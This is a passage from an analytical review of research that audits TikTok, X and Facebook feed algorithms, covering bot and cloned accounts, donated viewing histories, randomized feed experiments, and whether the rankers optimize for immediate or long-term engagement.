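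The partisan lean in TikTok's recommendations may not last. During the 2024 campaign, Ibrahim and colleagues found that accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations favouring their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. Pecher and colleagues found the opposite, and suggest that their result may reflect political events in the United States at the time.

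A political skew doesn't require a political aim or a long horizon. *Auditing the audits* simulated a Twitter-like feed that ranked posts only by the predicted chance of an immediate like or retweet. Across all users, the feed appeared to amplify the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. When the researchers separated users by political leaning, the feed favoured the posts that each group agreed with.

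### How a myopic ranker drifts

A ranker with a discount factor of 0 could also have produced the climate-change result. Suppose it always shows the kind of video that the account has the highest estimated chance of finishing. Its starting estimates are based on other users, and each is given the weight of ten views: 5 finished out of 10 for dance videos, 4 out of 10 for cooking and 2 out of 10 for climate change.

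The bot skips three dance videos, so the estimate for dance falls to 5 out of 13, or 38%. Cooking is now highest at 40%. The bot then finishes ten cooking videos in a row, and the estimate for cooking rises to 14 out of 20, or 70%. Climate change stays at 20% because the ranker never shows it, although the bot would have finished every climate video. With dozens of unrelated topics to rule out, the same process could take days.

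The absence of climate videos is not good evidence against planning. A system that planned ahead might have tested a few early on, because finding a lasting interest would help it over many sessions, but TikTok may limit the topic by policy. Pecher and colleagues found that it often blocked searches about climate change. Popularity probably matters too, but it can't be the whole explanation, because accounts received more flat-earth videos than vaccine videos even though flat-earth hashtags had the lowest totals of any topic in the audit.

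Sudden changes are just as hard to interpret. Towards the end of the third and sixth days, the share of relevant videos in the political accounts' feeds dropped to about 20%. Pecher and colleagues called these periods exploration. Boeker and Urman had also seen sudden shifts, usually around weekends. They assumed software updates were the cause and smoothed the shifts out of their data. Neither team could check its explanation against TikTok's records.

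An advantage of automated accounts over human volunteers is that the auditor knows exactly which videos the accounts would finish. But the auditor still doesn't know the ranker's predictions, and so can't tell whether it passed over a video that it predicted would do better in the short term.

### Copying an account's history

Another weakness of paired accounts is that they get different feeds from the first session onward, even if they follow the same rules, so their histories soon differ. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) solved much of this problem in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* by copying one account's history to others, which they call cloning.

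They ran TikTok's mobile app on simulated Android phones and recorded the messages it sent to TikTok's servers, including records of which videos an account had watched or skipped. To copy the account, they rewrote these messages to appear to come from a new account, signed them with the app's own security function, and sent them. TikTok's servers received the same viewing history for the new account, even though it had not played any of the videos.

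To check that this worked, the researchers trained one account on cooking videos, copied it four times and created three new accounts for comparison. They then requested the next 200 videos for all eight accounts without reporting any as watched or skipped, so that measuring the feeds would not change them. The original and its copies received similar shares of cooking videos, with no statistically significant differences, and all five received far larger shares than the new accounts.

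The check could miss a difference of several percentage points between two copies. If cooking makes up 40% of both feeds, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 13 points between samples of 200 videos, at the 99% confidence level the researchers used.

Kaplan and colleagues used the method to study whether people can get rid of a topic they no longer want to see. They chose cooking, fitness and sports betting, and ran the experiment five times for each, making fifteen runs. Every run had three phases of 200 videos:

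1. An account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results, then watched every video on the topic that appeared in its feed and skipped the rest. In the example runs that the paper reports, the topic made up 44.5% of the feed for cooking and betting and 38% for fitness. Accounts that skipped everything saw 8.5% for cooking and 1.5% for each of the others.
2. The researchers made four copies of this account. Two skipped everything. The other two watched videos on the topic but then marked them "Not Interested".
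3. One account from each of these pairs carried on as before, while the other went back to watching the topic.

Skipping videos on a topic and pressing "Not Interested" both reduced the topic's share of the feed. In a preliminary test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for those that skipped them and 4.75% for those that pressed "Not Interested". In the main experiment, the button worked significantly better than skipping in ten of the fifteen runs.

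The researchers counted a relapse if the account that went back to watching the topic received significantly more of it than the account that kept rejecting it:

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

These results show that the feed often responds when someone starts watching a topic again, but not that TikTok had saved the old interest for later use. A new account that started watching cooking videos might also receive more of them, and the comparison accounts in the third phase can't rule this out because they skipped every video. A ranker that updates its estimates after every video would produce relapses even if it did no long-term planning.

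### How close copied accounts come to a matched comparison

Estimating a discount factor requires comparing two users like Maya and Leo, whose immediate payoffs are equal but whose futures differ. Auditors who use copied accounts don't need to know everything the system has on record about a user, as long as the record is the same for both accounts. Copied accounts therefore come closer to the required comparison than any other method in these audits.

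The copies still don't match the original account exactly. Kaplan and colleagues could reproduce the original account's viewing in the feed but not the 25 videos it had found by searching, and each copy is a new account on its own simulated device. These differences matter less when researchers compare copies with each other, as in the second and third phases, than when they compare a copy with the original.

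The larger problem, noted earlier for duplicate accounts, is that accounts with identical histories also have the same expected futures. Once the accounts behave differently, the system can revise its predictions about tonight as well as next month. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, an account that skips cooking videos is less likely to watch one now, so the immediate payoffs no longer match.

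To satisfy the exclusion restriction described earlier, an auditor would have to change something that affects only the future. Declared age doesn't qualify, because it immediately affects what TikTok can earn from an account. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) paired accounts of minors and adults with the same interests and found that the minors received fewer formal advertisements.

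Varying the pattern of past visits is more promising. In principle, an auditor could give two accounts the same list of watched and skipped videos but different dates, so that one appeared to visit every day and the other only occasionally. Kaplan and colleagues did not try this, and TikTok's servers might reject altered dates. Even if the servers accepted them, a myopic ranker might also treat the two accounts differently. Occasional visitors might watch for longer, or prefer different videos, when they open the app, and TikTok's models might have learned this from real users.

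## TikTok: what donated user histories show

The viewing history that a TikTok user downloads and donates can cover more than a year of real behaviour, while the longest of the bot audits lasted 16 days.

### What donors hand over

*Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that others have since borrowed. Donors requested a copy of their data in TikTok's settings, an option that stems from European data protection law, and waited a few days for the file. When they opened it on the researchers' website, software on their own device removed private messages, contact details and IP addresses. Donors had to share their viewing history but could choose which of the other remaining fields to include. The researchers paid $5 for the viewing history, $1 for most other fields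 and $4 for a survey.

The viewing history in a donated TikTok file lists a link to each video and the time the person started it. Other fields give the times of likes, shares, searches, follows and logins. Comments appear without the videos they belong to. The file does not include the videos TikTok considered but did not show, the scores it gave them, or the user's group in any company experiment. It also doesn't show whether a video came from the For You page, the feed of followed accounts or a search.

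The file also doesn't record how long the person watched each video, as the Data Transfer Initiative notes in *Tiktok Video Browsing History*. Researchers infer this from when the next video starts. If one video starts at 20:00:00 and the next at 20:00:12, they infer that the person watched the first for about 12 seconds. This method fails when someone closes the app, so Zannettou and colleagues treated any gap above 105 seconds as a break and left those viewings out of their time totals. The rule suits short clips, but it also excludes a three-minute video that somebody watched to the end.

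### Rising use, steady attention

Zannettou and colleagues collected 9.2 million video views from 347 people, dating from July 2020 to February 2022. They lined up the histories by day of use and followed them for 120 days. The average donor watched 107 videos on the first day and more than 200 a day after day 80. Daily viewing time rose from about 29 minutes to more than 50. Donors also liked a growing share of videos, and for creators they did not follow, that share rose from 6% to 12%. But the share of videos they watched to the end stayed at around 45%.

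The researchers inferred that TikTok probably prioritizes time spent and likes over getting people to finish videos. That would fit the leaked document, which listed time spent and retention as the measures to optimize. The researchers suggested that the completion rate may have stayed flat because it is hard to predict which short videos a person will finish. They also suggested that TikTok may deliberately mix in videos that people will skip, because the mixture keeps them on the app longer, an effect they compared to gambling. The second explanation would be a form of long-horizon optimization only if TikTok expected the skips, and the files do not show whether it did.

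Donors followed about 40 accounts on average at the start and 350 after 120 days, but the share of their viewing that came from followed accounts stayed near 10%. Zannettou and colleagues suspected that TikTok was limiting these videos, perhaps to hold attention. But donors were less likely to finish them than videos from accounts they didn't follow, so a ranker that optimized only for the next view might have limited them too.

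The rise in viewing is hard to attribute to the algorithm, partly because every donor was still an active user. Suppose 100 people each watch for 30 minutes a day. Four months later, half have doubled their viewing and half have left. Total viewing is unchanged, but researchers who recruit only current users will find that viewing doubled. Zannettou and colleagues repeated their analysis with the 26% of donors who had 120 days of activity and got similar results. This rules out a changing mix of donors as the cause, but the sample still excludes people who quit.

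They also counted only the days when a donor used TikTok, so someone who switched from 30 minutes every day to an hour every other day would appear to have doubled their use. The gaps between visits are the most direct evidence about retention in the file, but the researchers left them to future work.

### How much of the feed past behaviour explains

*TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, by Karan Vombatkere and colleagues, used 220 of the same donors to estimate how much of a feed is exploitation, meaning videos chosen to fit known interests, and how much is exploration. The researchers examined the first 1,000 videos in each file. They labelled a video "exploit" if it met at least one of these conditions:

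- It had the same creator as any of the previous 50 videos.
- It shared a creator or hashtag with one of those 50 that the user had liked or watched to the end.
- It shared a hashtag with any video the user had ever marked as a favourite, or with an earlier one from an account the user followed.

Everything else counted as "explore". The researchers grouped related hashtags and ignored generic ones such as #fyp.

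Just over half the videos qualified as exploitation. Some would qualify by chance, so the researchers shuffled videos between donors and applied the same test. About 20% still qualified. The researchers estimated that TikTok exploits users' interests in 30% to 50% of recommendations, subtracting all of that 20% for the low end and none of it for the high end. If instead every personalized video qualifies and a fifth of the others do so by chance, the personalized share is 37.5%, because 0.375 + 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.5.

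Vombatkere and colleagues also ran five bots, which watched, skipped, liked and followed according to fixed probabilities. About 31% of the bots' videos qualified. The researchers had expected a figure between those for the shuffled histories and the real ones, since the bots had no consistent tastes. But three of the five never liked or followed anything, so their videos could not meet the conditions that depended on those actions. This would have lowered the bots' share even if TikTok had treated them exactly like people.

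The same difficulty affects the finding that likes and follows drive personalization most. Donors in the top quarter for exploitation had liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% in the bottom quarter. Liking more videos gives later ones more chances to be labeled exploitation, so the labeling method would produce some of this difference whatever TikTok did.

In 2025, Mosnar and colleagues tested TikTok with bots and got results near the lower end of the 30% to 50% range. Results were clearly lower for accounts that followed creators. The researchers suggested that TikTok might be exploring more than before, but TikTok may never have registered most of the bots' follows.

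An "explore" label shows only that the researchers found no link between the video and the user's past behaviour. TikTok might have chosen the video because similar users liked it. If it was exploring, the aim may have been to learn about the user or to prevent boredom, a motive that Franziska Roesner, one of the researchers, suggested in an interview with the University of Washington (2024).

### Looking at the videos themselves

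The same hashtag can cover unrelated topics. For example, #reddye appears on videos about hair and on videos about food colouring. Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, therefore used a machine-learning model that converts a video's images and sound into a list of numbers, with similar videos getting similar numbers. They used these numbers to sort 2.65 million videos from 100 donors' histories into 100 groups, such as pets or people talking while they cook. In a check, 22 people could distinguish videos in the same group from a random selection 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

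The researchers then added up inferred watch time. On an average day, donors received videos from about 52 groups but spent half their time on five of them. Over six months, a donor's top five groups took up about a fifth of the time, because about four of the daily top five changed from one day to the next. Masood and colleagues concluded that TikTok exploits a few interests heavily each day and explores by rotating them.

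Some of this turnover may be due to chance. If a person had 20 equally strong interests and chance decided which five ranked highest each day, an average of 3.75 of those five would change from one day to the next. The researchers measured 3.96. But under the same assumption, five of the top ten would change, and they measured about seven, so chance probably doesn't explain all of the turnover.

They also tested whether liking a video immediately brings more of the same, as is commonly believed. Across more than 83,000 likes, the ten videos after a like resembled the liked video less than the ten before it. Likes could still have an effect, because people may press "like" towards the end of a run of similar videos, and the run might have ended sooner without the like. TikTok's website also loads 5 to 11 videos at a time, so if the app does something similar, TikTok had already picked some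 of the next ten before the like.

Over the months, donors also spent more time on TikTok and watched less popular videos, which could be a sign of gradual tailoring. But the drop in popularity could also be a measurement artifact, because the researchers collected popularity figures after the donations, when videos from the start of a history had had months longer to gather likes than videos from the end.

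Masood and colleagues tried to predict whether a user would watch more than 10% of a video, which users did about half the time. Their best model was right in 70% of cases, which isn't accurate enough for an auditor to tell reliably whether TikTok had passed over a more appealing video.

### A newspaper's collection and a call in France

The Washington Post gathered TikTok histories from nearly 900 American users, covering 14.8 million videos. Online Journalism Awards' *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’* calls this the largest database of TikTok user data ever assembled. The Post used it to measure how "sticky" different topics are, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?* (2025) explains. For each video on a topic, journalists counted how many of the previous 50 videos and how many of the next 50 were on the same topic. They averaged the change between the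 two counts separately for videos people watched almost to the end and videos they skipped.

Undoing the effect of watching one video took an average of 1.3 skips for cats or politics and 2.2 for mental health. To illustrate with invented numbers, if watching a mental health video added 1.1 such videos to the next 50 and skipping one removed 0.5, undoing the effect would take 1.1 / 0.5 = 2.2 skips. A TikTok spokesperson called the method incomplete and said it did not reflect how the recommendation system works.

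Stevie Chancellor, who studies AI at the University of Minnesota, suggested to the Post that people who see many of these videos might stay on TikTok longer or spend more money later. She also thought the effect might be entirely unintentional. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, suggested that people want the topic only some of the time. That could lead even a myopic ranker to keep showing the topic. If people who skip one mental health video often watch the next, a skip is weak evidence of lost interest, and a ranker that accurately predicts the next view will reduce the topic slowly.

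The Post's comparison also can't control for changes in a person's interests. Someone going through an anxious month may watch, search for and like more videos about anxiety, and the feed may be responding to all of these actions.

TikTok for Science's *Did TikTok fuel the violence of autumn 2026 in France?* (November 2026) reported on 964,000 public videos about that autumn's French protests. Images of violence accounted for 14% of views. Public view counts do not show who saw what, so the researchers are asking adult users to donate their viewing histories from January 2026 onward, which would include the months before the protests began. People who saw many protest videos may be more likely to respond.

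### Who donates, and what goes missing

Few of the people researchers approach donate their data. RECENS's *Data Collection Process* (2023) reports how many people remained at each step of a study of TikTok and four other platforms. Of 80,000 people invited, 6,832 clicked the link, 2,569 started uploading and 783 finished. The final sample of 758 was less than 1% of those invited.

Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, asked more than 900 German Facebook users to donate their data. About 80% were willing, but only a third of those managed to do it. People who trusted researchers were more likely to succeed, while people who trusted Facebook were less likely.

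Payment can also change who takes part. Zannettou and colleagues aimed their advertisements at Americans, but 52% of their donors were in Africa. The researchers thought the money might have been more attractive there. They also caught 31 attempts to donate the same history again under another email address.

The files record what people watched fairly accurately. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025) compared exports with recorded network traffic and found every video view and like in TikTok's files, with times correct to within five seconds.

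Other records are less complete. All 347 of Zannettou and colleagues' donors had the same two-month gap in their likes, so an auditor can't be sure that a video with no recorded like wasn't liked. Exports also don't go back to the day someone joined. Across 49 users, *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* found that many histories were about 180 or 455 days long. The first 1,000 videos in a file may therefore come from well into a person's time on TikTok, although Vombatkere and colleagues treated them as the beginning.

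Researchers must also look up each video from its link, and some videos are no longer available. Zannettou and colleagues could not retrieve 17% of the videos in their data, and Masood and colleagues were missing about 30% of a typical donor's videos. TikTok deletes some videos itself, so a study of harmful content may be missing many of the worst examples.

Donors can also create gaps by deleting entries before sharing their data, a step Wedel and Ohme studied in *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*. These deletions can distort the entries that remain. If someone watches one video for 12 seconds and the next for 28, then deletes the second entry, the first will appear to have been watched for 40 seconds.

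### Following a taste or shaping it

Better files would not solve the main problem, which is that the feed and the user influence each other. Suppose a donor's history shows a growing interest in running:

| Month | Running videos as a share of the feed | Share of running videos the donor finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 45% |

One explanation is that the donor has joined a running club, and their interest grows by half each month whatever TikTok shows. Another is that the videos create the interest: a month in which they fill 10% of the feed raises the completion rate by 10 percentage points, and a month at 15% raises it by 15. Both explanations fit the table exactly, and adding more donors with the same pattern would not show which is correct.

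Even if a donor's feed fills with running videos before the donor starts finishing them, the order of events doesn't show whether TikTok created the interest or predicted it from people with similar histories.

Randomly varying the feed could separate the two explanations. An experimenter could take a large group of such donors, choose half at random, and hold running videos at 10% of their feeds. In the third month, these donors would still finish 45% of running videos if the running club is responsible, but 40% if the feed is, because each month at 10% adds only 10 points.

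TikTok could make this comparison with its own experiments, but the export doesn't show which experimental group a donor was in. Outsiders can add some variation themselves. Masood and colleagues used a browser extension to hide 30% of the videos at random from 34 people's feeds for ten minutes. People rated the session less engaging on average, with scores falling from 5.26 to 4.79 out of 7. Hiding 5% from another 21 people did not clearly change ratings. Ten minutes is far too short to change anyone's tastes, but an extension could run for months.

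Even a clear answer would leave the planning horizon unknown, because under both explanations the table fits a myopic rule that sets running videos' share of the feed each month to half the donor's current completion rate.

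## X and Facebook: experiments that change people's feeds

Researchers have randomly changed users' feeds on X and Facebook, which they cannot do when they study donated histories. On X, they have paid people to use one feed setting instead of another and reordered posts inside people's browsers. On Facebook, academics ran a similar experiment in partnership with Meta, Facebook's owner.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

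In 2023 X offered two tabs. "Following" showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. "For you" reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from accounts the user didn't follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to keep to one tab for about seven weeks that summer. The researchers assigned the tabs at random, regardless of which one each person had used before, and 4,965 people completed the study.

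This gave them two experiments. Among 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, they compared those who switched to the algorithm with those who stayed. Among the other 3,759, who had been using the algorithm, they compared those who switched it off with those who kept it. The table gives the differences in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for switching on. None of the differences for switching off was statistically significant.

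| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |
| Prioritized issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
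| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |
| Followed a political activist | +2.3 (−0.1 to 4.8) | −0.7 |

Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the policy and news questions. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off detectably changed which party people identified with or their hostility toward the opposing party (affective polarization).

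The group that switched off was three times larger, so a lack of data does not explain why switching off had no detectable effect. The answers to single questions are less conclusive. On the Trump investigations, for example, both results are compatible with a shift of two points in each direction. The index is stronger evidence that switching off does not reverse the effect of switching on. Its p-value for switching off implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes the −0.04 needed to reverse even the smallest plausible effect of switching on.

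### Why the effect can outlast the algorithm

Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, algorithmic and chronological. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had about 20% more conservative posts, about 3% more liberal posts, 27% more posts from political activists, and 58% fewer posts from news organizations.

People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues then checked what these people would see if they went back to the chronological tab. Conservative accounts supplied 9.0 percentage points more of the posts there (confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5) than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. That was a 60% increase, which implies a rise from about 15% to about 24%. The estimate is rough because only 599 participants across all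 groups supplied their feeds at the end.

These figures suggest how a myopic ranker could produce the asymmetry. Suppose Nora has always used the chronological tab, and 15% of the posts she sees come from conservative accounts. She switches to a ranker that shows her whatever she is most likely to react to that day, and she follows a few conservative activists whose posts it shows her. When she switches back, she still follows them, and her feed is now 24% conservative. Sam has used the algorithm for years and already follows such accounts, so when he switches to the chronological tab, his feed is 24% conservative from the first day. An experiment would find that switching the algorithm on had a lasting effect on Nora's feed and that switching it off had little effect on Sam's, even though the ranker never estimated anything about a later day.

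X may not have rewarded follows at the time. That spring, it had published ranking weights for ten predicted actions, and following an account was not among them. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists seven of the ten, including 12 points for a click through to a profile and −369 for a report. The other three were likes, reposts and replies. The profile click might have served as a rough proxy for follows, and X could have changed the weights before the experiment began in July.

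The asymmetry may also reflect a difference between the two groups of participants. The algorithm was the default, so everyone in the first experiment had at some point chosen to avoid it. Such people may value control over what they read, and may react differently to the same posts. The result held when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. A 2018 experiment in which people stopped using Facebook gives some support to their own explanation. Leaving the platform also removes the accounts a person follows, and political polarization fell.

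### What people react to and what they say they want

If people dislike the posts they react to, a ranker that maximizes reactions might drive them away in the long run. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what users react to with what they say they like. In February 2023, when X was still called Twitter, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten in the user's ranked timeline and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

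The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents than those in the chronological timeline (both by 0.24 standard deviations), and they expressed more anger (by 0.47). When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, participants rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated the ranked political tweets lower than the chronological ones (by 0.18).

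A system optimizing for outcomes a month away might be expected to avoid showing tweets that people dislike. Milli and colleagues similarly predicted that ranked tweets would leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test ranking changes for their effect on retention. Readers reported being slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. This prediction was the only one of the study's five hypotheses that failed.

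The failure is weak evidence against long-horizon optimization, because anger may also bring people back. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the ranked timeline increased the time people spent on the platform.

Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the tweets that participants said they wanted. It contained less anger and partisanship, mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward participants' political opponents stayed about the same. A company that ranked posts by stated preferences instead of engagement might therefore please its users more while showing them fewer opposing views.

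The study recorded each timeline only once, and the researchers acknowledge that the chronological baseline may already reflect the algorithm, since people tend to follow accounts it has shown them. In an invented example, a user's ranked feed is 27% conservative and the chronological one is 24%, so comparing them puts the algorithm's effect at three percentage points. If the chronological feed would have been 15% conservative without past ranking, the full effect is twelve points.

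### Reordering a feed without the platform's help

Switching tabs changes many things about a feed at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to change just one, without X's cooperation. The researchers' browser extension intercepted the "For you" feed before it appeared on screen and sent it to a server, where a language model scored every political post on eight attitudes, such as hostility toward the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The researchers targeted posts that expressed at least four of the eight.

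The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. For the first three days, the extension left everyone's feed alone. After that, it moved the targeted posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group. The extension could only rearrange posts that X had already sent, so the extra posts came from other participants' feeds.

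Participants rated their feelings toward the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). After a week, people who had seen fewer of these posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their controls (0.15 to 4.06), and people who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (−4.79 to −0.17). Both intervals come close to zero, but the effects run in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes. In-feed surveys also recorded changes in anger and sadness, which had faded by the final survey. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that it is unknown whether the change in feelings toward the other party lasts.

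The ranking rule in this experiment is public. It sorts the current batch of posts by their content and makes no predictions about the future, so its discount factor is 0. It still changed how people felt the day after the experiment ended. The researchers had chosen the rule because they expected it to affect attitudes by then. This longer-run aim was in their research plan, and someone who inspected the rule or a participant's feed would not have found it.

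The reordering had no statistically significant effect on engagement. Piccardi and colleagues concluded that any effect was probably small, but the figures are too imprecise to support much confidence in that. People who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of posts and liked 5.46%, compared with 0.52% and 4.48% for their controls. Differences of that size would matter to a company, but the study could not distinguish them from chance. A platform that tests changes on millions of users could detect much smaller differences and keep whichever version did better.

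### Averages that hide opposite effects

Automated accounts can test how X responds to different kinds of people without waiting for enough volunteers of each kind. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, researchers ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting at the November 2024 US election, after a law clinic had checked whether their approach was legal. The language model GPT-4o decided what each account would like, follow, read or ignore, according to one of 14 personas based on census and polling data. The accounts split their sessions equally between the two feeds and recorded more than 200,000 exposures to posts.

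Overall, toxic posts were 39% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, polarizing posts 32% and right-leaning posts 23%, while left-leaning posts showed no significant change. But toxic posts were 80% more common for accounts with left-leaning personas, with no significant change for right-leaning ones.

Right-leaning posts were more common in the algorithmic feed for both groups, by 22% and 25%, so the ranker was not simply matching each account's politics. A political aim could explain this, but so could a myopic ranker that rewards predicted replies. If real left-leaning users often reply angrily to right-wing posts, such a ranker would also show those posts to accounts that resemble these users.

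The researchers then varied the information X had about an account while its behaviour followed the same instructions. Of each persona's 80 accounts, 20 kept the persona's own profile, and the rest had a different birth date, a name suggesting a different gender, or an internet address in a different place. Averaged over all personas, these changes made almost no difference to how the two feeds compared. Two of 18 estimates were significant at the usual threshold, but neither was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

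The profiles seem to have affected what X showed, even though the average effects were near zero. For each of the six kinds of content the researchers measured, a joint test rejected the hypothesis that changing the profiles had no effect on any persona. Of 252 estimates for individual personas, 26 were significant, about twice as many as expected by chance. If an older birth date raises the share of toxic posts by two percentage points for one persona and lowers it by two for another, the average effect is zero even though both feeds changed.

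A test for planning could fail in the same way. Suppose a feed has a discount factor of 0.9, and a certain kind of post makes half of its users more likely to return and the other half less likely. The feed would show those posts more often to the first half and less often to the second. These changes might cancel out in an average over all users, leading an auditor to conclude that the feed was myopic.

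### What X's code shows and leaves out

X's published code doesn't describe the system that any of these experiments tested. The first release, in spring 2023, lacked key parameters, the trained models and the data, according to *What can we learn from Twitter’s open source algorithm?* from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. The missing data may be the most serious gap. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* says that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms usually behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm.

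PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that X began a new series of source code releases in January 2026, which Elon Musk promised to update every four weeks. X released working weights only on 13 August, along with the code that filters posts, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). That was three years after the 2023 experiment on X users.

The predictions that JOPR names in the August code are all about how a viewer will respond to the post being shown. None is about whether the viewer will return, but JOPR names only some of the roughly sixty predictions it counts. The ranker now gives points for a predicted follow, and following accounts is how the algorithm's effect on Nora would persist. The code does not show whether X rewards follows because they bring people back.

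The sizes of the weights don't help much either, because rare actions need large weights whether or not X values them highly. JOPR also describes a bonus for original posts by the viewer's mutual followers, which raises the weight on a predicted reply from 5 to 20. JOPR calls this "a bet on conversation", but the weight would be 20 whether X wanted more replies tonight or friendships that keep people on X for years.

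The code also leaves out the results of X's past experiments and X's reasons for keeping one weight and rejecting another. It does include a feature, off by default, that withholds a fixed set of posts from each viewer for testing, and a slot in the feed for surveys.

X's published code does not explain the conservative tilt. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers the version built on the Grok language model less transparent than it seems. Earlier code openly gave Musk's posts special treatment and measured Republican and Democratic posts separately. In the newer system, a tilt could come from patterns the model learned from users' past behaviour, even if no line of code mentions politics.

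In July 2026, Musk said that X would publish its entire codebase after a security review and invite third parties to compare it with the running system (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026). In December, Mick found that the public code still lacked one switch, which determines whether posts written to attract replies lose the points for predicted replies. He could therefore only guess whether the rule was in force.

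### Facebook's 2020 election experiment

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give a randomly chosen group of Facebook users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020, while a comparison group kept the ranked one. They published the results in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*. People with the chronological feed used Facebook less and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. A parallel experiment on Instagram had the same outcome.

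Gauthier and colleagues interpret the Facebook result more narrowly than the many readers who took it as evidence that feed algorithms have little political effect. Participants had been using a ranked feed before the study, so the experiment tested only the effect of switching it off. On X, switching it off had no detectable effect on attitudes either. If years of ranking had already influenced which accounts and pages people followed, three months without it might not reverse that influence.

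In the Facebook experiment, the comparison group's feed changed partway through the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranked feed around the election, in part to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes in their paper. For part of the study, the comparison group therefore saw an emergency version of the feed that Facebook did not ordinarily use.

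This matters most for the original finding that the ranked feed had a 40.9% lower share of content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed. Using a different dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. They concluded that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of the reported difference.

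A rough calculation shows how much the emergency changes could have affected the result. Suppose 10% of the content in the chronological feed was untrustworthy, compared with 5.9% in the ranked feed. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the study, that share would have been 5.9 / 0.76 = 7.8% without them. The ranked feed would still have had less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, but 22% less instead of 41% less.

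The real correction could be larger or smaller. Bagchi and colleagues classified news outlets by their ratings for factual reporting, while Guess and colleagues counted posts by users whom Facebook had penalized at least twice. The dates of the changes don't exactly match those of the experiment, and a surge of election misinformation could also have affected the 24% estimate.

Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. The emergency changes do not undo the randomization, because both groups used Facebook over the same three months. The comparison still measures the effect of a chronological feed against whatever ranking Facebook was running at the time, but the result is hard to apply to Facebook's usual ranking, before or after the election.

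Platforms don't have to register changes to their algorithms in advance, as researchers normally do with experiments. Bagchi and colleagues note that the public still does not know the timing or exact effect of most of the 63 changes. They warn that a company that knows it is being studied could adjust its feed to look better. An independent experiment such as the one on X doesn't need the company's permission, but the company can still change the ranking midway without telling anyone.

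### One effect, several possible objectives

Three companies could have identical feeds that promote conservative activists for different reasons. The first might rank posts by the reactions it predicts they will get tonight. The second might have tried many sets of weights and kept the one that retained the most users after six months. The third might have an owner who adjusted the weights until conservative posts rose. If researchers randomly assigned people to each company's ranked or chronological feed, they would expect the same results from all three. Randomization lets them attribute a difference between the groups to the feed, but it doesn't show how the company arrived at that feed.

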